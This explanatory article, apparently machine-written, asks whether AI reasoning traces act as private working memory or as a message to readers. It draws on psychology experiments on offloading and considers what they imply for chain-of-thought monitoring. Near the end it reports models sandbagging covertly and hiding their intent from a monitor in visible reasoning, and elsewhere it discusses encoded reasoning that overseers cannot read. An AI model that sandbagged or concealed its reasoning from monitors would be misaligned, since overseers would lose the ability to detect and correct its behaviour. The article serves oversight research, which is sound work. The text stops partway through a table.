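# Reasoning tokens as offloaded working memory, and what this means for overseeing AI models

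## Two roles for written reasoning and what each predicts

A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought (CoT) in research papers, is the text a large language model writes before it gives its answer. On a hard arithmetic problem, the model may write pages of partial sums, false starts and corrections before a one-line answer. AI developers read these traces, mostly with the help of other AI models, to look for signs of cheating, deception or goals that nobody gave the model. How much they can learn this way depends on whether the text is mainly memory, holding what the model cannot keep inside itself, or mainly a message that tells a reader what the model is doing and why.

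### How a model comes to write before it answers

Models process text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model itself is a neural network, a stack of layers of arithmetic whose settings developers adjust by training on vast amounts of text. One run through the stack is a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The software appends that token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

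S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the text after k new tokens, M is the network, and ⊕ stands for joining the new token to the end. S(0) is the user's question.

The stack has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much of a problem the model can work through in a single pass. Researchers call this limit the model's depth (Hashim, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it in the next pass and carry the calculation further.

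Older models wrote out their steps when a user asked them to think step by step, but developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to do it. The model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that training then shapes the trace only through its contribution to a good answer. The trace can therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, including an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likens the trace to a private workspace.

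That is much of its appeal to an overseer. The numbers inside the network are hard to interpret, and the final answer may show nothing about how the model reached it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents the trace as a chance to spot harmful intent or flawed reasoning before the model acts on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another model's actions and the text that model uses to plan them. Developers can then block a suspicious response, replace it with a safer one or pass it on for closer review.

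### A shopping list, a letter and a row of dots

In psychology, working memory is the small store of information that people keep in mind while they use it, such as the digit to carry in a sum. Korbak and colleagues apply the term to AI systems, where it means a store of intermediate results that the system can use in further reasoning. They argue that when a problem is hard enough, a transformer, the standard model design, has to use its reasoning trace as that store.

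Cognitive offloading means using a physical action to reduce the mental work that a task demands. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the psychologists Risko and Gilbert and gives finger counting and writing a note as examples. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* explains that writing a note frees capacity the person would otherwise use to hold the information, though people also weigh that gain against the effort of writing.

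A shopping list is this kind of offloading. "Milk, eggs, the thing for Tom" works if its writer comes home with the right goods, even though it gives no reasons, leaves out whatever the writer will remember anyway, and couldn't be used by a stranger. A letter explaining to Tom why dinner has moved to Friday succeeds if Tom understands it. Losing a page of the letter would confuse Tom but wouldn't change the day of the dinner.

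In the storage role, the trace resembles the list because it holds intermediate results that the model reads later. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down the partial results needed to continue, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else could follow, and skip the mental steps that led to them. The board would therefore be far from a full record of the person's thinking. The analogy overstates the forgetting a little, because in each pass the network can also use the calculations it made at every earlier token. But those calculations follow entirely from the text, so changing the text changes them too.

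In the communication role, the trace resembles the letter. Its content and wording suit a reader, and it explains what the model is doing or why. This explanation can be accurate, but it can also be a plausible justification for an answer the network had reached before the first word of the trace, and the text may show no sign of this.

A third possibility is the extra-computation role, in which the tokens help because they add processing steps, regardless of their content. Suppose the task is to decide whether any three numbers in a long list add up to zero. A model could print a row of dots before it answers. At each dot, the network could add one pair of numbers and search the list for a third that brings the total to zero. The last pass would then only have to check whether any search succeeded. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) describe this mechanism and its limit in *Let's Think Dot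 by Dot*. The calculations at the dots run in parallel, so filler tokens such as dots suit problems that split into independent parts. In theory, a transformer using filler can still solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems, while a long enough trace with real content can let it solve problems outside that class. Dots can't replace written intermediate results when each of many steps depends on the one before. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examines the same role in recent open-weight models.

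### Legible, faithful and monitorable

People who call a trace "transparent" may mean any of three things. Legibility is how easily an outside reader can understand the text. Faithfulness is how accurately the text describes what determined the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the overseer can see. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) applies the term "monitorability" to evidence of any kind, including actions and outputs. Most research on traces addresses the narrower question of what a monitor gains by reading them.

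A medical example adapted from Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, distinguishes the three. A model has to diagnose a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and age. The laboratory values are in unfamiliar units, and the model cannot reach a diagnosis without converting them. It converts them in the trace, in clear English, compares the results with the normal ranges and names a disease. The diagnosis also depends on the patient's age, but the network processes it within a single forward pass and the trace never mentions it.

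This trace is fully legible, but it is faithful about the units and not about the age. A monitor can use it to check whether the model converted the units, but the trace contains no evidence of whether age affected the diagnosis. If the model had recorded the influence of age in a private shorthand, the trace would have been more faithful but less legible, and a monitor with the key to the shorthand would have detected that influence even though a doctor missed it.

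The example also shows why the usual question, whether the model needed its trace, is too coarse. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of need. At the first, the model may not need the trace. At the second, it needs the trace to reach the answer, as with the laboratory units. At the third, it needs the trace to handle the property that the monitor is looking for. At the fourth, that property takes up its own run of consecutive forward passes. They expect traces to become monitorable at the fourth level if the run is long enough. This hypothesis is narrower than the common assumption that a trace is revealing whenever the model needs it.

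Monitorability depends on the reader as well as on the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a class of monitors, which must beat a simple baseline on cases they have not seen. A monitor may fail on a faithful trace about a subtle software flaw if it does not understand the flaw. A monitor may also succeed without using the trace if the final answer already reveals the behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists readability, faithfulness and detection as separate links in a chain, and adds that reading the trace must improve on watching the model's actions alone.

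*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of unfaithful trace: post-hoc, encoded and internalized reasoning. These correspond fairly well to the three roles of communication, storage and extra computation. In post-hoc reasoning, the model reaches its answer first and then writes a justification, so the trace communicates without serving as storage. In encoded reasoning, the trace stores useful information in a private convention of wording or punctuation that an outsider cannot read. In internalized reasoning, the trace gives the model extra computation in the form of more forward passes, but the text does not express the work done in them.

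### Five questions on which the roles differ

Overseers cannot directly observe whether a trace serves as storage or communication, but the two roles should lead to different results when someone changes the trace, the training or the model.

| Question | If the trace is storage | If the trace is communication |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the answer when someone alters the trace? | It changes, if the altered part held a result that later steps use | It stays the same |
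| What goes first when the trace must be shorter? | Explanation, courtesies and repetition | Working that the reader does not need |
| Can an outsider read it? | Perhaps, if the model's notation happens to be ordinary language | Yes |
| What happens when training penalizes some of its content? | The information survives in other words, or performance falls | The content disappears and performance holds |
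| What happens when the model can hold more internally? | The trace shrinks | The trace stays about as long |

Take alteration first. If the trace is storage, a wrong figure in the middle produces a wrong answer at the end, because the later steps build on whatever figure they find. If it is communication, the network has reached its answer by another route, and editing the account leaves that answer alone. A part of the trace is load-bearing when removing or altering it changes the answer, and Liu and colleagues offer three ways to test for this. They delete the trace, reword it, or replace it with an equally long trace from an unrelated problem, and each time they measure how probable the original answer remains. For deletion the score is

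(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

where p is the probability of the answer with the trace and q the probability without it. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.01 the score is about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, and the model needed its trace. With p and q equal it is zero. The rewording test looks for private codes, which a paraphrase would break. The replacement test picks out extra computation, since irrelevant text still supplies the additional passes.

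However, a changed answer is weaker evidence of storage than it may seem, because the network processes every earlier token, including those that were only commentary. A planted sentence such as "so the answer must be 7" might change the answer whether the written reasoning serves as storage or commentary. A specific effect is more convincing, such as the final total rising by one when one entry in a running sum is raised by one.

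Developers often want shorter traces because they cost less, and may apply a length penalty, which reduces the training reward for longer traces. A model that uses its trace as storage should then drop whatever the next step does not require, cutting reasons and restatements but keeping the bare figures. If the trace is written for a reader, the model should keep the conclusion and the main reason and cut the detailed working. OpenAI also raises the possibility that length limits lead models to reason less altogether.

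Text that serves as storage need not be legible to people, since only the model has to read it, whereas a message fails if its reader cannot follow it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each entry is a sum of products of earlier ones. The entry after 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A program that computes the sequence this way needs the earlier numbers, but nobody could infer the rule from them with certainty. If the program adds ten to everything it writes and subtracts ten from everything it reads, the record becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. The program works as well as before, but an outsider who takes the figures at face value will be wrong about every one. Korbak and colleagues still expect language models to write readably by default, because they learn from human text and keep its habits. Clear English in a trace is therefore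 compatible with either role, while gibberish that the model needs to reach its answer is strong evidence of storage.

The fourth question concerns optimization pressure on the trace, meaning any training signal that directly or indirectly changes the trace's content. Suppose training penalizes every mention of a certain shortcut. If the model was storing its plan for the shortcut in the trace, it must put the plan in other words or do worse at carrying it out. If the mention was only commentary, the model can drop it without hurting its performance and keep taking the shortcut. In both cases, the overseer may lose the warning while the behaviour continues. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". Developers can also apply this pressure unintentionally. Korbak and colleagues note that training answers to look good may also affect the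 trace, because much the same network produces both.

If the trace is storage, models that can hold more internally should write shorter traces and solve more problems without writing any reasoning. The range of problems a model can solve this way is its no-trace capability. If the trace is a message, its length should depend on what the reader needs to know, which a deeper network does not change. Even if the trace is storage, it may not shorten right away, because a model might keep writing steps it no longer needs out of habit until something in training, such as a length penalty, discourages it. Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between the necessity to think out loud and the mere propensity to do so.

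A trace, or even a single sentence in it, can play both roles. A shopping list written clearly enough for someone else to use still works for its writer. A line such as "that makes 14, so 28 remain" may supply a number for the next step and also keep a reader informed. It is therefore safer to apply the table's predictions to parts of a trace than to the whole, and finding that the model relies on one figure does not establish what role the surrounding paragraphs play. Levy and colleagues doubt that the two roles will always be so compatible. The most efficient record for the model may be opaque to people, and a trace that has to read as a clear narrative may have less room for what the model needs to store.

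## When people store information outside their heads

Comparing a reasoning trace to a shopping list is useful only if people use lists the way the comparison assumes. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, usually by giving people something to remember and a way to avoid having to remember it. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) divides the research into what leads people to offload and how offloading then affects their thinking. Its answer to the first question centres on metacognition, a person's ability to monitor and control their own thinking. For example, someone who expects to forget an appointment sets an alarm.

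Setting the alarm takes time and effort, so the decision involves a trade-off. Fröscher and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, call offloading optimal when people use it as often as necessary and as seldom as possible. For a single item, offloading pays when

v × (p_out − p_in) > c

where v is what remembering the item is worth, p_out is the chance of getting it right with the outside record, p_in is the chance of getting it right from memory alone, and c is the cost of making and consulting the record. A longer list lowers p_in. A slow or awkward record raises c. Most of the experiments change one of these two quantities and count how often people offload.

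### Looking again at the blocks

In *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) asked people to copy a pattern of eight coloured blocks. The pattern stayed in view while they picked loose blocks from a supply and built the copy in a separate area. Earlier research had mostly measured the limits of people's memory, but participants in this study could choose how much to remember.

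They chose to remember very little. Many looked at the pattern twice for a single block, apparently once for its colour before picking up a matching block and once for its position before putting that block down. Copying a block this way took about 3 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds when the person already remembered its colour and position. The researchers were surprised that people favoured the slower method.

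One of them, Pelz, repeated the task with real plastic blocks and a head-mounted eye tracker in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* (1995). Pelz told participants to work as fast as they could without mistakes. The fourteen participants averaged 1.51 looks at the pattern per block, and only one person averaged less than one look. In a preliminary experiment where the pattern was removed before copying began, people had reproduced up to four blocks with few errors. At that rate, the fourteen participants could have copied the whole pattern in two or three looks, but they used about twelve.

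Participants did build up some memory as they worked. They averaged 2.0 looks for the first block and 1.2 for the last. More than 90% of first blocks took at least two looks, compared with only 30% of eighth blocks. Pelz concluded that people fetch information just before they need it because holding it in memory takes more effort than moving their eyes.

If so, people should rely more on memory when looking takes more effort. When the researchers placed the pattern so far from the copy that people had to turn their heads to see it, the number of looks per block fell from 1.3 to 1.0.

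### The price of a look

In *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006) varied the difficulty of checking the pattern more finely. Participants copied a pattern of blocks on a computer screen with a mouse, as in some of the earlier experiments, but grey boxes covered the pattern, the supply of blocks and the copy, so that only one was visible at a time. In the third experiment, the pattern appeared after a delay of 0 to 3.2 seconds. Each of the six groups, of 16 to 18 people, worked with one delay throughout. The researchers discarded the first ten trials, during which participants were still adjusting.

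| Delay before the pattern appears (seconds) | Looks per eight-block trial | Length of the first look (seconds) | Blocks placed correctly after the first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

As the delay grew, people looked less often, studied the pattern for longer and placed more blocks from memory. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, 5.6 looks per trial would have meant almost 18 seconds of waiting, but people averaged 2.9 looks and waited about 9 seconds. The shift began with a delay of just a fifth of a second, which few people would consciously plan around. The effect also appeared without a delay. In another experiment, participants had to click a button to reveal the pattern, and shrinking the button from the size of the whole window to a tiny square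 cut the looks from 5.1 to 3.5.

Gray and colleagues used these results to challenge the idea that people avoid using memory even when avoiding it takes longer. They pointed out that the fast 1.5-second copies came at the end of a trial, when the person had already seen the pattern many times. Some of the memorizing had therefore happened during earlier looks, so the timings understated how long the fast method took. They argued that people have no special wish to spare their memory and drift towards whatever takes the least time.

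To test this, they wrote a program that chose how many blocks to memorize at each look. It had realistic human limits, including a chance of forgetting, and learned by trial and error with elapsed time as its only penalty. Its behaviour closely matched the participants' across the six delays. This is good evidence that saving time is enough to explain the pattern, though the results across delays alone cannot rule out a mild extra reluctance to memorize.

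Saving time on each step can make the whole job worse. In an earlier study that Gray and colleagues describe, Gray and Fu had people program a simulated video recorder. Some could see the programme details at all times, some had to click on a box to see each one, and some had to memorize them all before starting. The group that memorized the details made the fewest errors, and the group that had to click made the most. People in that group could check any detail with one click, but they often relied on imperfect memory because it was slightly quicker.

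### Longer lists, more notes

In the block task, the outside record already exists, and people only decide how often to consult it. In other experiments, people can make the record themselves. In a task that Risko and Dunn introduced in 2015 (described in Richmond et al., 2024), participants see strings of letters of different lengths and then report them. On some trials they must rely on memory, and on others they may write the letters down. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* (2025) cites this work among several studies in which adults offloaded more often as demands rose.

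In *Offloading items from memory*, Morrison and Richmond (2020) repeated and extended the experiment. Writing the letters down improved performance, particularly for longer strings. People with poorer working memory neither wrote more nor gained more from writing, although the researchers had expected them to write more.

The same pattern appears when people have to remember to do something later. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which participants drag ten numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box on a screen. Before they start, they receive special instructions, such as to drag number 3 to the top instead. They can keep this in mind, or immediately move circle 3 next to the top edge so that its position reminds them when its turn comes, much as people leave a parcel by the front door so they don't forget it.

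Participants set far more reminders when they had three special instructions than when they had one. They also set more when arithmetic questions interrupted the task. Both conditions made people less accurate when they had to rely on memory alone, so people set more reminders when their memory was more likely to fail.

Offloading improves performance on memory tasks on average. In *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, Burnett and Richmond (2025) pooled the experimental literature and found a larger benefit when experimenters forced people to offload than when people could choose. People given the choice may sometimes rely on memory when a note would have helped, which could explain the gap. Offloading also narrowed the differences between people, presumably because a written list is equally reliable whoever wrote it.

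### Choosing between memory and reminders

To find out whether people choose well, an experimenter needs to know what the best choice would have been. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, solved this with a points system. Participants did a harder version of the circle task, with several special circles at once. On some trials, they could choose to rely on memory and earn full points for every special circle they got right, or to use reminders and earn fewer points per circle. The reduced rate changed from trial to trial. On other trials, the researchers gave participants no choice, to measure each person's accuracy with and without reminders.

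Suppose a person remembers 60% of the circles unaided and gets 95% right with reminders. Each correct circle is worth 10 points without reminders, so the person averages 0.60 × 10 = 6 points per circle from memory. If a correct circle is worth 8 points with reminders, the average is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 points, so offloading is better. The two options break even when a correct circle with reminders is worth 6 ÷ 0.95, or about 6.3 points. Below that value, the person would score more by relying on memory, even though reminders would still make them more accurate.

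Real participants forgot about 45% of the circles without reminders and about 5% with them, but they still used reminders more often than was worthwhile. Someone with the accuracy in the example who accepts reminders at 5 points per circle earns an average of 4.75 points per circle, 1.25 less than they would earn without reminders. Later studies found the same bias towards reminders, and people who showed a strong bias in one session tended to show it in another.

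How often a person sets reminders does not, on its own, show whether they are biased. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues describe a comparison in which older adults set more reminders than younger adults but showed no significant bias, because their memory was worse and they needed the extra help. The younger adults set fewer reminders but still set too many. This is close to the distinction between a model that needs to think out loud and one that merely tends to, and it is a reason not to treat the length of a reasoning trace as a measure of need.

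### Confidence, effort and habit

Part of the bias comes from people underrating their own memory. The same person, who remembers 60% of the circles, might believe the figure is 50%. Memory would then seem worth only 5 points, and reminders would seem worthwhile at any rate above about 5.3. Given that belief, it is sensible to accept an offer of 6 points, but the person then earns 5.7 on average, when memory would have earned 6.

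There is direct evidence that confidence matters apart from ability. In one experiment in the review by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, participants' predictions of their own accuracy were unrelated to their actual accuracy (a correlation of −0.01), but still forecast who would set reminders. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (Boldt and Gilbert, 2019) found that less confident people set more reminders even when they had to come up with the strategy themselves.

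Gilbert, Bird and colleagues changed people's confidence by giving some participants easier practice trials and by describing the same level of performance either as excellent work or as leaving room for improvement. Encouragement and easy practice raised confidence without affecting accuracy, and participants who became more confident relied less on reminders. However, one group ended up overconfident and still used more reminders than it should have, so low confidence cannot explain that group's bias.

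People also show this bias partly because they dislike mental effort. Sachdeva and Gilbert reasoned that paying participants for performance should affect those who were avoiding effort, but not those who had misjudged their memory, since they were already trying to choose the better option. Payment reduced the bias but did not remove it. Habit also contributes. In an experiment by Scarampi and Gilbert, people who had first been made to use reminders tended to keep using them once they could choose freely, and people who had first relied on memory tended to keep relying on it.

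The evidence on confidence is mixed. Richmond et al., who compared the letter and circle tasks, did not find that underconfident people offloaded more. But correcting people's judgements of their memory seems to help. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) linked biased choices to people misjudging their memory, and found that a short training procedure brought their use of reminders closer to the optimum.

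### What happens to memory afterwards

Writing something down can free memory for learning something else. Storm and Stone (2015) had people study a file of words on a computer, then either save it or close it without saving before they studied a second file. People who had saved the first file remembered more of the second. Psychology in Action's *Cognitive Offloading* explains that this benefit disappeared when people couldn't trust the computer to save the file. People seem to stop holding information in memory only when they expect to be able to retrieve it.

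People tend to forget information that they store outside their heads. The experiments in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* used a pattern-copying task much like the one with blocks, followed by a memory test. In the first, with 172 participants, the researchers made it harder to look back at the pattern. People looked back less and copied less well, but they remembered the pattern better afterwards. In a later experiment, participants had to look back as much as possible, and those who knew about the memory test in advance made up for almost all of the memory loss. The forgetting therefore seems to come more from choosing not to learn the information than from having an outside record of it.

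Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, tested what people forget when they offload information. Participants first studied two lists of 20 unrelated words, which they could save and use during the test. They then studied a list of 48 words from eight categories, such as fruit or dairy products. They could save this list too, but none of them could open it during the test, and only half knew that beforehand. Offloading weakened memory for the individual words and for how they belonged together. Someone who loses a saved shopping list may therefore forget both that it included milk and that it had a dairy section.

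These experiments are too short to show whether years of offloading weaken memory more generally. PsyPost's *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* reports a study by Fellers and Storm in which offloading reduced how well people learned the things they were supposed to do. Scarampi and Gilbert, by contrast, found that people who had been using reminders did no worse afterwards on new trials without them. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues think the fear of lasting harm is overstated and add that going without reminders has its own drawback, since people forget far more.

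### Three regularities

People offload more as the load on memory rises. Studies have found this with more letters or special instructions to remember, and with interruptions. This fits the trade-off, because a heavier load makes unaided memory less reliable. The evidence is less consistent on whether people with poorer memory offload more. Morrison and Richmond found that they didn't, but Gilbert, Bird and colleagues found that they did in the circle task. If these findings carry over to language models, they support comparing one model's traces on easy and hard problems more than comparing the traces of two different models.

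People offload less when offloading takes more time or effort. The block-copying results are especially persuasive because the change was gradual, with no threshold at which people switched from looking to remembering. Each extra fraction of a second it took to look made people rely a little more on memory, and sometimes led to mistakes.

People also seem to store information that is hard to keep in mind, rather than information that would explain their actions. In the circle task, a 3 beside the top edge shows where the circle must go but not why. In the block task, people looked up a colour or a position when they needed it. The trade-off gives a reason to expect this, because recording an explanation that the task doesn't require takes extra effort without making success more likely.

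This third regularity is an inference, though, because none of these experiments gave participants an explanation that they could write down or leave out. *Take a load off* (Richmond, Kearley and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers know relatively little about how people decide what to offload. A proper test would give people a task with both hard-to-remember intermediate figures and reasons for each step, let them make notes for their own use, and count how often they wrote down the figures and how often the reasons.

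### Where the comparison with a model is weak

People decide whether to write something down, and they can decide badly because they misjudge their memory, whereas a language model's habit of writing comes from training. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the program that Gray and colleagues built learned a human-like balance between looking and remembering by trial and error, with no beliefs about its own memory. But that program was penalized only for time. A model rewarded only for correct answers has no penalty for extra words, so the human results give no reason to expect a short trace from it unless developers penalize length.

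When a person sets a reminder they do not need, low confidence is one likely cause. But a model may write out an unneeded step from habit alone, so an overseer should not read the extra step as a sign that the model doubts itself.

The tasks also differ in how closely they resemble a reasoning trace. Looking back at the blocks is more like a model rereading the user's question, which stays in its context throughout. The letter and reminder tasks are closer to a trace because people create the record they later use. In the block experiments, though, the main effort was consulting the record, whereas a model uses most of its computation to write it, one forward pass per token.

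The effects on memory apply least to models. A person who writes down a list learns it less well, but usually remembers some of it if the list goes missing. A model's network does not change while it writes an answer, so putting a figure in the trace does not weaken any memory of it elsewhere. If someone deletes the trace, the model has only the question and whatever it can work out again in its remaining passes.

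## Writing for oneself and writing for a reader, in people and in models

Psychologists have asked people to describe things either for their own later use or for somebody else, and then checked who could use the descriptions. These older studies come closer to testing whether people write down reasons as well as facts, which the experiments on offloading did not test.

### Descriptions for oneself and for a stranger

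In *"Inner Speech" and "External Speech"* (1968), Krauss, Vivekananthan and Weinheimer asked people to name colours. Some chose names that they would use themselves to identify the colours later, and others chose names for another person to use. When participants later tried to match names to colours, they did best with names they had written for themselves, less well with names that strangers had written for other people, and worst with names that strangers had written for their own use. A name like "the green of our kitchen door" would work well for someone who grew up with the door but would help almost nobody else.

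*The Effects of Intended Audience on Message Production and Comprehension* (Fussell and Krauss, 1989) compared descriptions of abstract shapes that people wrote for themselves with descriptions written for others. According to the summary in *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* (Rogers, Fay and Maybery, 2013), the descriptions written for others were longer, and strangers identified more of the shapes from them. The descriptions people wrote for themselves contained more idiosyncratic comparisons. In a follow-up, people wrote for a particular friend, who understood the descriptions better than a stranger did.

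Rogers and colleagues ran their own version with 100 students, who described 18 shapes for themselves or for one, four or nine other people. The students wrote less for themselves, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more. The number of other readers made no difference, so the writers seem to have distinguished only between themselves and anyone else. New students then tried to match the descriptions to the shapes. They did better with descriptions written for other people, by a smaller margin of about half a standard deviation.

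In a second experiment, the describers sat in the same room as the readers and exchanged typed messages with them. Their opening messages averaged 10 to 14 words, about as short as the notes people in the first experiment had written for themselves. The describers seemed willing to say little at first and clear up confusion later. Terse wording is therefore a poor sign that a text is a private note. A better sign is that the author can use the text and a stranger can't.

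### Thinking aloud and explaining

People can also put their thoughts into words while they work. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, distinguished between saying what is already in mind and explaining it. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in their head might say "720, 144, 864". They already have those numbers in mind, so saying them only takes a little time. If a psychologist asks for an explanation, they might add that they split 36 into 30 and 6 because multiplying by 30 is easy. This makes them think about something the calculation did not require. Ericsson and Simon predicted that explaining, unlike simply thinking aloud, would change how people performed.

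Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the prediction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance compared with working in silence (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

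*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens a model's chain of thought to thinking aloud, where each spoken step feeds back into the reasoning. The meta-analysis suggests this comparison is slightly off. Thinking aloud doesn't make people more accurate, presumably because they already hold the steps in memory, but a model can do significantly better when it writes its steps out. In that respect, a trace is more like working on paper than thinking aloud.

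A model may do better when it writes a reasoning trace, but this does not prove that the trace is serving as memory. If people solve problems better when they have to explain themselves, writing for a reader can help the writer too, perhaps by exposing a skipped step. A model might benefit from writing for the same reason.

Explanations may also be untrue. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, much as an observer would, because they cannot see the real one.

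Ericsson and Simon answered that such questions ask for information the person never attended to. The shoppers could not report the effect of position because they had never thought about position. The two views are more compatible than they first appear. Someone who says "720" in the middle of a multiplication is reporting a number they are using, while someone who says they chose the stockings for the knit is inferring the reason for their choice. If reasoning traces work similarly, an overseer has more reason to trust the intermediate results in them than the stated motives.

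### Private and visible reasoning in models

A reasoning model can write for itself and for a reader within one response. It first produces a reasoning trace, which some companies call extended thinking, and then an answer for the user. According to *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the model usually uses the trace to try an initial answer, correct itself and explore alternatives in a chatty, human-sounding tone, and then sets out an orderly step-by-step solution in the visible response.

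*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) compared the private traces and visible answers of seven reasoning models on 3,138 mathematics problems. Another model divided the text into steps and labelled the kind of thinking in each. Two people who labelled a sample of the steps agreed closely with the automatic labels. Steps that checked or judged earlier work made up 9.3% to 25.6% of the private traces, depending on the reasoning model. The visible answers gave a compressed version of the thinking in the traces.

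In one example, a mechanic repairs tyres on two days. The model works out takings of $520 and $480 and subtracts to get $40. It then writes "Wait, that seems straightforward" and repeats all the same sums. A reader who wants the answer doesn't need the repetition, so an answer written for that reader could leave it out. It is less clear what the repetition does for the model. Checking can catch mistakes, but a model that learned from human working might also recheck easy sums out of habit.

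The comparison is limited because the visible answer comes after the trace, when the model has already done the work and can simply write it up. When a company does not show researchers the private trace, they sometimes elicit reasoning in the visible output instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether this is a good substitute.

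The study covered six models, some open and some proprietary, and found that private and visible reasoning differed in the same few ways:

- planning how to construct the response
- talking to oneself
- verifying results
- backtracking from an approach that has not worked
- using signposts to organize the text

For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell private from visible reasoning with over 90% accuracy. But a classifier trained on other companies' models did poorly on Anthropic's Claude models, so models don't all share one private style.

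Tone alone is weak evidence of what the text is for, because a model could pick up "hmm, wait" from transcripts of people solving problems and use it wherever its developers had not trained it to write more formally. But the differences grew on harder problems and in cases where the reasoning materially changed the final answer, which would be odd if they were only a matter of tone. This pattern fits a trace that serves partly as working notes, although hard problems also leave more room for false starts, which would produce some of the same features.

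The results were more striking when the researchers gave models a reason to hide something. In one set of experiments, models tried to sandbag (do badly on a test on purpose) while knowing that a monitor would read their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded covertly 47% of the time when it reasoned in the visible output and 8% of the time when it reasoned in private, because it tended not to state its intention in visible reasoning. In a second set, which tested whether models would follow hints, the behaviour was again much harder for monitors to detect in visible reasoning.

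This is the clearest sign, in either people or models, of text that changes with its audience. The visible reasoning behaves like a message that the model can edit to mislead its reader. Why the private reasoning was so much more candid is less clear. Perhaps the model needed to write down its plan in order to carry it out, as we would expect if the reasoning serves as working memory. Or perhaps the model was trained to present itself well in its answers but not in its private reasoning. The second explanation doesn't depend on the reasoning serving as memory, and it would make the candour fragile.

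An overseer gains a lot from access to a model's private reasoning traces. OpenAI found that monitoring traces was substantially more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting it studied. A visible explanation that looks like a trace may not offer the same advantage.

### Traces that outsiders cannot follow

If a trace is a private note, outsiders should sometimes struggle to read it. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) seemed to provide strong evidence of this, finding gibberish in many traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Jose ran the model three times on each of 100 difficult science questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score how hard each trace was to read.

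The result depended on which company hosted the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code but used Novita as the host instead of Targon. Higher scores mean less legible traces. The figures for the original run are recalculated from Jose's data.

| | Original run (Targon) | Repeat (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
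| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

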